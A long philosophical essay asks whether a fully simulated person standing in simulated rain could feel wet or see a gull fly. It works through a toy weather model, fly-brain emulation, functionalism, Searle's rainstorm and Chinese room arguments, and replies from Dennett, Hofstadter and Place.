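# Whether a simulated observer can feel rain or see flight when the computer is dry and still

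## What a simulation is, and what "inside" and "outside" mean

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether a person who existed only as part of a computer simulation would have experiences. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulating a rainstorm stays dry, and some conclude that a computer simulating a mind will feel nothing. Opponents reply that experience is how things are for the one who has it, and that a technician who finds the machine dry and motionless has not yet learned anything about that. Much of the dispute depends on words that people use in more than one sense, especially "simulation" and "inside". These senses are easier to distinguish in a simulation small enough to work through by hand.

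### A storm in a table of numbers

Picture a vertical slice of air, ten cells wide and ten high. For each cell the computer stores a temperature, the grams of water vapour in a cubic metre of the air, and the grams of liquid water in it. Under each column it stores one more number, for the water that has reached the ground. At any moment these 310 numbers are all there is to the storm. A rule then changes them:

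1. Find the most vapour that air at the cell's temperature can hold.
2. If the cell has more than that, turn the excess into liquid, and warm the cell by about 2 °C for each gram, because condensing water gives off heat.
3. Move the liquid down one cell or, from the bottom row, onto the ground.
4. Blend each cell's temperature and vapour with those of the cell upwind.

Take a cell with 12 grams of vapour. According to the table in Engineering ToolBox's *Air*, a cubic metre of air can hold 12.8 grams at 15 °C but only 9.39 grams at 10 °C. At 15 °C, then, nothing condenses. Suppose the wind cools the cell to 10 °C and leaves its vapour as it was. The cell now has 2.61 grams too much, though less than that turns to liquid, since every gram that condenses warms the air and lets it hold more. Between the two temperatures the limit rises by about 0.68 grams per degree, so if *x* grams condense,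 the cell settles when

12 − *x* = 9.39 + 0.68 × 2*x*

which makes *x* about 1.1. The cell ends up at 12.2 °C with 10.9 grams of vapour and 1.1 grams of liquid, the liquid drops to the cell below, and the model has produced some rain. The computer then applies the same rule to the new numbers, and so on for as long as anyone lets it run. Real forecasting has this shape too: in the Finnish Meteorological Institute's *The atmosphere within a computer*, each calculated state serves as the starting state for the next time step.

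Early forecasts were not much bigger than the toy. Fred Bushby and Mavis Hinds completed the first British one in 1952, on a 12 × 8 grid with points 260 km apart and a time step of one hour. According to the Met Office's *History of numerical weather prediction*, their 24-hour forecast took four hours to compute, or ten minutes for each simulated hour. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) says its system now holds 452 billion values for a single moment, spread over 51 parallel versions of the forecast, with grid points 9 km apart and 137 levels of atmosphere. None of those values represents a raindrop. Most clouds are too small for the grid, so ECMWF includes them through assumptions about their effect on temperature, moisture and wind.

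The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) collects several definitions of a simulation. Under the narrowest, a simulation is a program that works out the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step, in effect an equation solver. Stephan Hartmann's looser definition requires only that one process imitate another. This report uses a definition close to Hartmann's, in which a simulation is a process in a computer that someone has set up so that its states follow the states of some other system, step by step. The other system need not exist, so the toy storm counts even though it copies no real storm. It would still count if its physics were poor, which Ramón Alvarado's definition, also in the encyclopedia, is meant to allow.

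"Follow" has to mean more than "match", though. If the cell had started with 9 grams of vapour, no liquid would have formed, and the ground below would have stayed at zero. A film of the numbers would show the same sequence as the original run, but changing a number in one frame would not affect the next. Unlike the film, the program has a causal organisation, meaning a pattern of which states cause which others, including what would happen if some part were different.

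### Adding Mara and the gull

Mara is a simulated person who stands in simulated rain and watches a simulated gull fly past. To add her to the model, a programmer would first need a far finer grid, one with individual drops. Mara would then need a body, meaning numbers for the position of each limb, the temperature of each patch of skin and the water lying on it, with rules for how muscles move joints and how cloth soaks. She would also need senses, so that when a drop lands on her cheek and cools that patch of skin, a rule makes a simulated nerve fire faster. Finally, she would need a brain, a very large set of simulated neurons, each with a rule for when it fires and which others it affects. Some of those neurons drive muscles, so Mara can turn up her collar, and the next drop lands on the collar instead of her neck.

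The gull needs much the same, plus wings that push on the simulated air. Light from the gull reaches Mara's simulated eyes, the gull's image moves across her retinas, and her eyes turn to follow it. Nothing in the host machine, the physical computer running the simulation, moves across a room.

Nobody can build Mara, but a cruder version of the loop exists for a fruit fly, and it shows how much the word "simulated" can obscure. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026) describes joining a model of about 140,000 fly neurons and some 50 million connections to a simulated body with 87 joints. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, a few of its outputs steer the body, and the movement changes what the senses pick up next. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When virtual dust gathers on the fly, it activates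 touch neurons in the antennae, and the fly stops to groom. The fly's case resembles Mara's on a smaller scale, with dust in place of rain and antennae in place of a collar.

But the simulated fly is incomplete. Eon Systems' head of engineering told The Transmitter, for *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The company concedes that the fly's visual input is "decorative" for now and has little effect on its behaviour, that the team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that hunger, learning and hormones are largely missing. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that a wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay. It also says flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Bing Wen Brunton's team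 at the University of Washington then connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a fly's body and, with enough training of the link between the two, got it to walk, which suggests that lifelike behaviour proves little about what produces it.

It hardly matters to users of a weather forecast whether the model copies only the weather's behaviour or also the processes behind it. ECMWF has run a machine-learning forecast alongside its physics-based one since February 2025 (ECMWF, *Integrated Forecasting System*), and a farmer can use whichever gets the rain right. For Mara the difference may matter a great deal. A puppet trained to shiver and say "I'm soaked" would match a person's behaviour without any of the steps that produce it in a person. Mara's simulated brain is assumed to follow the causal organisation of a human brain, in as much detail as turns out to be needed. This is an assumption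 because, in September 2026, IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* still described a working copy of one person's brain as a prospect.

### Experience, the inside view and the outside description

The standard phrase for what is in dispute comes from Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), which holds that an organism has conscious experience just when "there is something it is like to be that organism", something it is like *for* the organism. Feeling cold rain on the neck is an experience in this sense, and so is seeing a gull cross a grey sky. This definition does not depend on any theory of what produces experience, and it does not require intelligence, language or a sense of self. Nagel thought experience was widespread among animals, though he admitted that the simplest ones are hard to judge. He wrote about organisms, and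 it is debatable whether Mara is one, so it is safer to ask whether there is anything it is like to be her.

Mara's inside view is how things are for her, if there is any way they are for her. Without the "if", the definition would assume that she has experiences, which is the point in dispute.

An outside description is anything that a person outside the simulation can establish about the host machine, the program or the simulated world. An engineer can report that the machine is dry, sits in a rack and draws so many watts. The engineer can also print out the rules, or report that Mara's coat has taken up 200 grams of water and that the gull is eleven metres off the ground. Reports about the coat and the gull are still outside descriptions, although they concern things "inside the simulation". The everyday word "inside" can mislead here, because something can be in the simulated world without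 having an inside view. The raindrops are in that world, and nobody supposes there is any way things are for a raindrop. Nagel's example of bats was meant to bring out the difficulty of saying how far the engineer's reports could ever reveal an inside view.

### Functionalism

The usual reason to expect a machine to have an inside view is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with an admittedly simple account of pain, as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. On this account, any state that plays this role in a creature is pain in that creature.

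Feeling wet could get the same treatment. Philosophers often put such definitions in a form that David Lewis worked out from a technique of Frank Ramsey's, in which variables replace the names of the mental states:

There are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that cold water on the skin tends to cause *x*, and *x* tends to cause *y*, *z* and shivering.

Here *x* is the feeling of being wet, *y* might be the belief that it is raining, and *z* the wish to get indoors. The full version would say much more about each. The sentence contains no mental words or words for neurons. If one kind of nerve activity plays the part of *x* in humans, something made of silicon could play it elsewhere. This is multiple realisation, the idea that different materials can realise the same mental state. The older rival view, that each type of mental state is a type of neural state, seems to imply that creatures with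 brains unlike ours cannot share our mental states.

Two features of the definition may affect whether it applies to Mara. First, it removes only the mental terms and keeps the words "water", "skin" and "shivering", so whether Mara meets it may depend on whether simulated water on simulated skin counts as water on skin. Second, it uses the word "cause", so a functionalist needs the host machine to instantiate the role, that is, to be a real case of it and not only a model of it. A kettle instantiates boiling, while a graph of its temperature does not. Functionalism allows silicon to have feelings, but it doesn't by itself imply that a computer has them because it runs a simulation of a brain.

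Not everyone grants even the first part. Nagel denied that an account of functional states captures the subjective character of experience. In *Simulation Scenarios*, a reply to David Chalmers, Godfrey-Smith (2025) argues that some of the reasons for thinking the material does not matter, probably the main ones, are not good.

### Headsets, vats and Mara

Much of what people say about life in a simulation concerns someone quite unlike Mara. Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of being in Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt from his book *Reality+* (2022). A "biosim" is a biological being who is outside the simulation, in the ordinary spatial sense, but takes sensory input from it and acts on it. Neo in *The Matrix*, whose living body is in a pod, is a biosim. Mara is a "pure sim", a simulated being whose brain is simulated too. This report calls her a simulated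 observer.

A visitor with a headset is only partly a biosim, because she sees and hears rain falling around her but still feels a dry sleeve. A brain in a vat is a more complete case, because a computer supplies every signal that its nerves would have carried. With the right signals it would presumably feel drenched, and it would be no less conscious than any other brain in the same state (whether its word "rain" would mean what ours does is a separate question). Because biosims have ordinary biological brains, Chalmers can use them to set aside the question of whether the simulation itself could be conscious. Mara has no such brain, so intuitions from virtual reality or *The Matrix* settle less about her than they seem to.

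### Four questions

"Can Mara feel the rain?" runs together at least four questions.

1. Is there wetness in the simulated world? When the number for water in Mara's coat goes up, is a coat wet, or is there only a record that stands for a wet coat?
2. Does Mara feel wet?
3. Is she right to say "I am wet"?
4. Is there anyone there to feel anything?

The gull raises the same questions: whether anything flies, whether Mara sees it fly, and whether what she says about it is true. The last question also applies to the gull itself, since it has its own simulated brain.

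Ordinary cases show that these questions can have different answers. An unconscious man lying in the rain is wet but feels nothing. The brain in the vat may feel wet even though it no longer has a scalp. Someone with a numb hand can see water on it and correctly say that it is wet. In Mara's case, the answers are only partly linked. If nobody is there to have experiences, she does not feel wet, but there might still be wetness in her world, and her words might still be correct in the way that a rain gauge's reading can be. If somebody is there, it does not follow that she feels cold rain. Her experience could be of another kind, or much fainter than ours.

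## The argument that simulated rain wets nobody

Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves everyone dry bears mostly on whether there is anyone in the simulation to feel anything. Two years earlier, the philosopher Daniel Dennett had said much the same about a hurricane while defending computer simulation.

### Dennett's hurricane

Dennett (1978), in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, argued against philosophers who thought that a good simulation should be indistinguishable from the thing simulated. Nobody expects to get wet beside a meteorologist's model of a hurricane. Expecting to would be roughly like "cowering before the word 'lion'", because the model takes in descriptions of weather conditions and gives back descriptions of what a hurricane would do next. A meteorologist needs a theory of hurricanes to write such a model. Turning the theory into a program exposes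 its gaps and makes it possible to study thousands of storms that never happened. The program might display its output as a picture of a vortex moving up the East Coast, but the picture is only a convenience that the program doesn't depend on.

In the paper, which also appears in his collection *Brainstorms*, Dennett then imagines a similar program for pain. Someone types in that an anvil has fallen two feet onto a person's left foot, and the program prints that the person hops about on the right foot, screaming. A sceptic complains that this covers only behaviour, so Dennett adds sentences about nerve fibres, memory and attention, a statement that there is a pain in the left foot, and a description of how it throbs. The sceptic objects that nothing pain-like is happening in the computer. Dennett agrees, and replies that there is no low pressure inside the hurricane computer either. The program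 was only meant to state a theory of pain, and even someone who believed in an immaterial soul could write such a program.

Dennett continues that building a machine that has pain, if the sceptic wants one, is a separate project, in which the computer has to do things and not just describe them. He converts his program into a robot by putting its sentences into the first person and replacing the word "tremble" with a flywheel that shakes the cabinet. But in a footnote he admits that the line between doing and describing is not sharp. Terry Winograd had written a program that moved blocks in a world that existed only inside the computer, and Dennett asks whether the program was doing something or describing it when it "put" a cube on a table.

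The same difficulty arises with Mara. When she turns up her collar, she might be only an elaborate description of a woman in the rain, or she might be acting in surroundings that are also in the machine. A computer modeling a hurricane leaves the room dry, but that doesn't show which of these is true.

### Searle's fire, rainstorm and milk

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues against strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He accepts weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. Near the end of the paper, after his main argument, he asks why so many people had believed the strong claim. He says they should have been suspicious, because nobody thinks that a simulated five-alarm fire will burn the neighbourhood down or that a simulated rainstorm "will leave us all drenched". He sees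 no more reason to think that a simulation of understanding understands anything. A simulation requires only the right input and output and a program that turns one into the other. Searle thinks that people who take this for the real thing confuse simulation with duplication, and that this is "the same mistake, whether it is pain, love, cognition, fires, or rainstorms".

Searle thought that people could in principle duplicate a mind, by which he meant reproducing the causes that bring it about. In his view, a man-made machine with neurons sufficiently like ours could think, and one with some other chemistry might too. He treated the second possibility as an empirical question, like whether anything without chlorophyll could photosynthesise. But he rejected the idea that running a program would be enough for a machine to think.

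Searle then compares the mind with lactation and photosynthesis. No one would expect a simulation of either to produce milk or sugar. His main subject is intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about something, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather. He considers it a biological phenomenon, as likely as lactation to depend on its particular biochemistry. Most of his opponents would have called themselves materialists, but he accuses them of dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate, because they treat the mind as something that could exist in any material.

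Searle repeated the argument in April 1982 in The New York Review of Books, in a review of *The Mind's I*, an anthology that Dennett had edited with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He added the examples of hurricanes, a simulated engine that powers no car, and the flow of currency in a depressed economy. He also discussed thirst, which is a feeling, so the review is more relevant to Mara than the paper on understanding. The kidneys secrete renin, which leads to the production of angiotensin. Angiotensin enters the hypothalamus, in the brain, and triggers neuron firings that were, as far as anyone knew, a large part of the cause of thirst. A programmer could simulate that sequence on a PDP-10 computer and then have it print "Boy, am I thirsty!" Searle saw no reason to think that the computer would be thirsty.

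Searle then imagined running the program on a machine made of millions or billions of old beer cans, with levers and windmills. The cans bang together in a pattern that exactly matches the neuron firings, until one pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. Searle knew his opponents might reply that nobody can be sure such a machine isn't thirsty. But strong AI holds that the right program is all there is to a mind, which implies that the machine *must* be thirsty.

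### What follows from being a simulation

This material supports several arguments, some much stronger than others. The most modest correctly places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a simulated thing is really present, because the fact that a computer simulates something is never by itself a reason to think so. A computer running a model of a heatwave warms the room, but it would warm the room just as much running a model of an ice age. When the simulated thing is really present, some other fact about the machine explains why.

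For the same reason, a simulation of something is no evidence that the real thing is absent. The computer simulating the heatwave, for example, is warm. Knowing only that a computer is simulating Mara therefore doesn't tell us whether she feels cold.

Functionalists can accept all of this. If they think Mara feels the rain, it is because the host machine has the causal organisation that makes a brain conscious, and simulating a brain in detail is one way to give a machine that organisation. David Reichert makes this point in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness* (2026), where he calls the simulation a means to an end. He accepts the rainstorm as a reminder that simulations don't automatically inherit the properties of what they simulate, which is how he reads its use in a recent paper by Anil Seth. So the burden-of-proof argument works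 against someone who says that a perfect simulation of a brain is obviously conscious because it is perfect, but it doesn't count against any further reason they give, which has to be discussed on its own merits.

### From fires and stomachs to minds

Many people hear something stronger in the passage, an induction from other simulations to simulated minds:

1. Simulated fires burn nothing, simulated storms wet nobody, and simulated stomachs digest no food.
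2. Minds are like fires, storms and stomachs in whatever respect explains these failures.
3. So, probably, simulated minds feel nothing.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Adding engines and milk to the list of examples does little to support that premise, because we already know why each of these simulations fails to produce the real thing. Fire is a reaction between a fuel and oxygen, rain is water, and the program supplies neither fuel nor water. But nobody has a comparable account of feeling cold that explains why a simulation must leave it out.

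Searle's list also contains only one kind of case. A 2009 post on the blog Conscious Entities offers a letter as a counterexample. A letter that someone types on a computer and sends as an attachment is a real letter, though it may never exist on paper. Dennett found another in control, in a reply to Searle that The New York Review of Books printed in June 1982. A computer that controls an oil refinery is not simulating control of the refinery. (Arithmetic is the example that philosophers discuss most, and it needs a fuller treatment.)

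The depressed economy on Searle's list supports his argument less well than his other examples. An economist's model of a recession puts nobody out of work, but a bank balance is also a number in a computer, and it is real money. The two differ in what they are connected to, since shops and employers will act on the balance but not on the model. Computers evidently imitate some things and really do others, so we can't generalize from Searle's examples to feeling until we know which kind of thing feeling is.

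The observed cases also all fall outside the dispute. Anyone can hold a hand near a computer simulating a fire and notice that it doesn't burn, but nobody has examined a working simulation of a human brain and found experience missing. The observers in Searle's examples are always people in the room with the computer. Hofstadter, whose dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* discusses simulated storms, replied that the rain might be wet for people simulated along with it.

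### Whether the choice of rain begs the question

Critics say that Searle assumes what he set out to show. According to the Conscious Entities post, he chose an example that depends on its material, since whatever isn't made of water isn't rain. Assuming that consciousness depends on its material in the same way simply denies what the other side asserts.

Reichert considers two readings of the comparison and finds both weak. If it means that a simulation of consciousness, in the sense of a fake, isn't consciousness, it is true by definition and no functionalist disagrees. If it means that a simulated brain isn't a brain and therefore isn't conscious, it assumes the very inference that is in dispute. Reichert adds that simply assuming a simulated brain would be conscious also begs the question.

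Searle's best answer is that he had grounds for treating minds like rain. Simulating any other natural process does not seem to produce it, and what we know about thirst suggests that feelings are natural processes too. Anyone who makes an exception for minds should therefore explain why. A commenter on the Conscious Entities post defended Searle along these lines, insisting that consciousness is a physical phenomenon and that logical processes cannot produce physical phenomena.

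The usual reason for making an exception for minds is that brains and computers both process information, while storms don't. Searle anticipated this reason and argued that it fails on either meaning of "processing information". If the phrase includes knowing what the information is about, as a person does when working out a sum, then computers don't do it, because their symbols mean nothing to them. If it only means taking something in, transforming it and putting something out, in a way that an observer can describe as information processing, then stomachs and rainstorms do it too, and it no longer sets brains and computers apart.

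This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the phrase "information processing" alone. It is weaker against a functionalist, who means something more specific. A rainstorm may count as processing information under some description, but no parts of it are related to each other in the way that the neurons in Mara's visual system are related to those that move her eyes. Searle would say that the computer resembles a brain in this way only under an interpretation, an idea he later extended to all computation.

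The physiology of thirst also supports his argument less than it seems to. It shows that a particular chemical sets off particular neurons, but not whether thirst requires that chemical or just something that makes the brain respond when the body is short of water. A functionalist can describe the same sequence, from kidney to hypothalamus to the urge to drink, as a causal role.

The charge of circularity is unfair to the 1980 paper as a whole, because Searle argues on separate grounds that no program is sufficient for a mind before he mentions the rainstorm. It is fair against people who quote the rainstorm alone as a refutation.

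### The Chinese room

With that separate argument in place, Searle's case becomes a deduction. Applied to Mara, it goes like this:

1. Brains cause minds, so anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers equal to those of brains.
2. Running a program does not, by itself, give a machine such powers.
3. So running the program for Mara's brain is not, by itself, enough to give her a mind.

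The first premise is trivial, as Searle says, because it requires only that whatever produces minds be able to produce them. It doesn't specify which features of the brain are responsible. If the crucial feature were the brain's causal organisation, a computer might have it too. The comparison with milk holds only if minds depend on specific causal powers of brains that programming can't supply. This is the second premise, which Searle supports with the Chinese room, an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes as one of the best known in recent philosophy.

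Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese symbols and a rule book in English for matching incoming symbols to outgoing ones by shape alone. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are questions about a story, and the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese. Searle concludes that no program is sufficient for understanding. In the 1982 review he extends this to feelings, arguing that he could also work through every step of the thirst program without getting thirsty.

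Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, quotes a later version of the argument, which Searle reduced to three propositions. The first is that programs are purely formal, or syntactic, meaning they specify operations on symbols according to the symbols' shape. The second is that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, or meaning, and the third is that minds have meaningful contents. Searle concludes that having a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

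The most common objection is the systems reply. It grants that the man doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system of man, rules and stored symbols does. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. There would then be nothing in the system that wasn't in him, and he still wouldn't understand. It doesn't follow, without some further principle, that the system wouldn't understand. If the man worked through Mara's program in his head, he would not feel rain on his neck, but that is consistent with the suggestion that Mara might.

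When Dennett emphasized the difference between a system and its parts in The New York Review of Books, Searle replied that he had never denied it. He argued that neither the man nor the system has any way to attach meaning to the symbols. This may be right, but it restates the premise about syntax and semantics, and the Chinese room story no longer provides independent support for that premise.

### The water pipes

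A second objection to the Chinese room, the brain-simulator reply, is the closest to Mara's case. Suppose the program simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain instead of following rules about stories. Defenders of the reply ask why we should think the Chinese speaker understands if the machine doesn't.

Searle first remarks that this is an odd thing for a believer in strong AI to say, because the view's appeal was that we could understand minds without studying brains. He then imagines the man operating a huge system of water pipes instead of manipulating symbols. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When a question arrives, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and after all the right "firings" an answer comes out. Searle finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese.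 He says the simulation copies only the formal structure of the firings and misses the brain's causal properties, in particular its ability to produce mental states.

It's hard to know how much to trust one's reaction to the pipes, because if they did understand something, they would probably do it too slowly for us to notice. Even the simulated fly has some 50 million connections. At one valve a second, day and night, the man would need about nineteen months to turn each valve once. Elsewhere in *Brainstorms*, Dennett imagines a conscious being just like us except that it lives ten thousand times more slowly. It would take nearly an hour and a half to say a word that takes us half a second. We would struggle to recognise that as speech.

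Searle's word "formal" also leaves out the pipes' causal organisation, in which a valve that sticks changes what happens further along. A program that is only text on a shelf has no effects, and Dennett points out that it can't even add two and two. Once it is running, it changes how the machine responds to inputs. Dennett thinks that reorganising an object in this way is what could give it a mind. He and Searle therefore agree that causal powers matter but disagree about which ones do.

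Searle accepted that a suitable program could control everything a human body does, including what it says about its feelings. In The New York Review of Books, Dennett asked what the extra powers Searle attributed to the brain would then do, since if those powers are physical, they must have physical effects somewhere. Searle answered that two systems can behave alike but work differently inside, as a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed. That is a fair point against judging minds by behaviour alone, but Mara's simulated brain is also supposed to match a human one inside, at least in its causal organisation.

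He also denied that these powers were mysterious. Neurons produce thirst, which is a higher-level feature of the brain, much as liquidity is a feature of water that results from how its molecules behave. This is a better comparison than milk, which leaves the body that makes it, but it doesn't clearly favour either side. Alcohol and mercury are liquid too, so liquidity doesn't require one particular kind of molecule, but a simulation of water isn't liquid.

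In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett allows that the brain's material might be essential in one way, because perhaps only organic tissue can run the right program fast enough to steer a body through the world. That speed would matter for a robot in real rain, but not for Mara, whose rain slows down along with her brain. Dennett says that an intelligence could slow down without loss if events around it slowed by the same factor.

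Even if Searle is right about the pipes, his conclusion is narrower than the slogan about dry computers. He argues that a program is not enough by itself to produce a mind, but he does not show that a particular machine running the program has no mind. In the 1982 review he concedes that "we certainly couldn't rule out" the possibility that the electrical properties of a PDP-10 reproduce some of the brain's relevant powers. He says that stones and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff but gives no test for the right kind, so an engineer who accepted his whole deduction would still not know what to look for in the computer that runs Mara.

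## The reply that the rain is wet for those inside it

A year after Searle published his rainstorm example, Hofstadter imagined people standing in a simulated storm.

### Drenched people in a simulated hurricane

*A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, dated May 1981, has three speakers: Chris, a physics student, Pat, a biology student, and Sandy, a philosophy student who defends machine intelligence. They discuss Alan Turing's suggestion that a machine can think if it can pass for a human being in a typed conversation. Pat objects that passing would show only that the machine simulates thought well. Chris agrees, since physicists routinely simulate atoms and galaxies without mistaking the simulations for the real thing. When Sandy mentions Dennett's simulated hurricane, Chris adds that its 200-mile-an-hour winds don't tear up the computer's memory and its rain doesn't flood the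 machine room.

Sandy replies that the programmers claimed to simulate only certain aspects of a hurricane. Sandy's more important objection is that Chris is wrong to imply that the simulation has no wind or rain in it. There is none for us, but a detailed enough program could include simulated people on the ground, who would experience the storm just as we experience a real one. In their minds (or "simulated minds", if Chris prefers), the hurricane would be genuine, "complete with drenching and devastation".

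Sandy says Chris assumes that all observers can judge equally well what is going on, when it may take a special vantage point, or "computational glasses", to see the wind and the rain. Chris answers that however wet the storm seems to simulated people, it will never be "genuinely wet". Sandy thinks this confuses two levels, because the flood and the damage are the broken links and drastically changed values in the structures coded in the computer's memory, and someone searching for broken wires won't find them. Chris protests that nobody has ever associated this kind of devastation with hurricanes, and that by such a standard anything could be one. Sandy accepts that we recognise hurricanes by their effects, because nobody has ever found an essence of hurricane in the eye of a storm.

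Sandy is talking about two different kinds of observer. The simulated people are out in the rain, while the person with the computational glasses is a programmer in a dry room who has learned to recognize rain in the computer's memory. Better glasses would improve the programmer's description of the storm, but they wouldn't show anyone what the storm is like from inside. So Sandy could be right about the glasses but wrong about whether the simulated people feel anything.

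Chris also concedes too much, denying that there is real wetness in the simulated world but allowing that the storm might *seem* wet to the people there. If it seems wet to them, they are having experiences, which a sceptic about Mara needs to deny.

Pat's objection is better. Sandy has compared reading the computer's memory to amateur radio, where an operator who hears only Morse code will still speak of the person at the other end. Pat replies that the radio operator is hearing from a real person, whom the decoded signal reveals as a shadow reveals an object. Pat's point is that there is no storm behind the computer's patterns for decoding to reveal.

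Pat is right that there is no storm anywhere else, and there is no Mara anywhere else either. If she exists at all, what happens in the machine must be enough for her to exist. But a running simulation is not much like a shadow, because its parts affect one another. Changing the temperature of one cell in the toy storm changes the neighbouring cells at the next step, whereas bending one edge of a shadow leaves the rest as it was. The simulation has its own causal organisation, which functionalists think is what matters for a mind.

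Sandy then backs off, admitting that it is "pretty silly" to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane, though less silly than it first appears. But when Chris mentions that astrophysicists have already stretched the idea of an earthquake to cover "starquakes" on neutron stars, Sandy takes up the example, and later asks what would stop us from calling a simulation of every atom in a hurricane a hurricane. Chris suspects that Sandy is stretching the word "be". Pat remarks that Sandy was supposed to be backing off, so Sandy does so again and turns to thought, an abstract pattern that already occurs in billions of physically different brains. Pat asks how anyone could tell that the same pattern was occurring in a computer. Sandy can only suggest the Turing test, and Chris complains that it tests only external behavior.

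Sandy could have conceded from the start that the simulated hurricane isn't wet. The simulated people might still feel drenched, as a brain in a vat might, so even if Pat is right about the storm, Pat may be wrong about what the people in it feel.

### The argument in steps

Applied to Mara, Sandy's reply becomes a short argument:

1. What an experience is like for a subject depends on the subject's own states.
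2. The dryness of the host machine is a fact about what carries Mara's states, and is not itself one of her states.
3. So the dryness of the host machine does not show that Mara feels dry.

Here, a physical thing "carries" a state if the state depends on that thing's activity, as a person's thoughts depend on the activity of a brain. Ordinary cases support the first premise: two people in the same cloudburst can feel different things if one has a numb face. Some philosophers believe that experience also depends on the subject's relations to her surroundings, but adding this to the premise would change little. Mara's surroundings are a street, a gull and some rain. They don't include the rack that holds the host machine, since no light from it reaches her eyes.

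The second premise relies on the difference between conditions in the simulation and conditions in the machine room. The simulated conditions include the temperature of Mara's cheek, the water on her collar and the firing rates of her nerves. The physical conditions include the humidity of the room and the voltages in the chips. Every simulated condition depends on physical ones, but no rule turns moisture in the room into moisture on her collar. Some data centres cool their computers by immersing them in liquid. If engineers moved Mara's program to one of those, nobody would expect her to feel wetter, so there is no reason to think a dry computer makes her feel drier.

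The argument works much better against the inference that Mara feels dry because the machine is dry than against the inference that she feels nothing at all. If experience requires the chemistry of living cells, which takes place in water, then a dry machine would be a sign that the chemistry was missing, and Mara would feel neither wet nor dry. But anyone who reasons like this has a theory about what can carry experience, and needs to defend it with something other than the observation that the floor is dry.

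### Nothing in the head has to fly

The physical system that carries an experience can have quite different properties from what is experienced. When someone watches a gull fly across the sky, their brain stays still and in the dark. The brain is also mostly water, but that doesn't make a person walking through a desert feel wet.

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place called the opposite assumption the "phenomenological fallacy". It is the mistake of supposing that someone who describes how things look or feel is describing the literal properties of objects on a kind of internal cinema screen. His main example is a green after-image, the patch of colour that can linger after staring at something bright. Nothing green is in front of the person or in the brain. If the person were reporting a green object inside them, physics could not account for it. Place thought that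 a mistake of this kind had led the physiologist Charles Sherrington to treat mental events as a second series running alongside the physical ones.

According to Place, we first learn to describe things around us and only later learn to describe our experiences, by comparing them with the things that normally cause them. To call an after-image green is to say that one is having the sort of experience one normally has when looking at a green patch of light, which can be true even if nothing is green. Place says the same about movement. When a stationary light appears to move, a physiologist can explain the report just by finding a brain process of the sort that normally occurs when the person watches something that is really moving.

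Suppose an engineer opens the rack, finds nothing wet or flying, and concludes that nobody in the simulation feels rain or sees a gull. She is making the mistake Place described, but as an outside observer. She has searched the computer for wetness and flight, which are properties of what the simulated observer would be experiencing. If Place is right, she should look for a process of the kind that goes on in people when they feel rain.

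Place was defending the hypothesis that consciousness is a process in the brain, not the possibility of machine consciousness. Someone could accept everything he says about after-images and still deny that anything without neurons has experiences. The distinction between carrier and content therefore doesn't presuppose functionalism, which helps the inside-view argument. But the distinction only shows which properties a carrier can do without, not which ones it needs.

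Morris takes the reply further in a popular version, *Rain and the brain*. He points out that the brain constructs the feeling of wetness from electrical signals sent by the skin, which doesn't feel wetness itself, and concludes that this feeling is a simulation. The physiology helps his case, since it shows that someone can feel wet without water reaching the brain. But the conclusion uses "simulation" too loosely. Nobody set up the brain to follow some other system step by step, and if constructing a sensation from signals counts as simulating, the word no longer distinguishes Mara from the rest of us.

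Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, distinguish more carefully between duplicating a thing and realising its organisation. A duplicate of water would have water's physical constitution, which simulated water lacks. But simulated water might still play the causal roles of water within its own domain, so that a virtual body floats in it, salt dissolves in it, and skin registers its coolness. Kanai and Ma think that people who object that the computer is dry have mistaken a failure of duplication for a failure of realisation. Of the roles they list, the effect on skin matters most for Mara. A simulated drop cools a patch of her cheek and a simulated nerve fires faster, whether or not the drop counts as water.

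### Gravity in two worlds

On the discussion site LessWrong, a user called dfranke used gravity instead of rain to make Searle's point. The post, *We are not living in a simulation*, disputes the assumption that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom relies on in arguing that we may be living in a simulation. Dfranke imagines a universe that contains only two spheres the size of Jupiter, orbiting each other under Newton's laws. An ordinary PC could simulate it and answer any question about the spheres' gravity, but it would exert no more gravity than it does when switched off. Dfranke argues that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are also physical phenomena, so it is "magical thinking" to expect a computer to have them because it correctly calculates what a person would feel.

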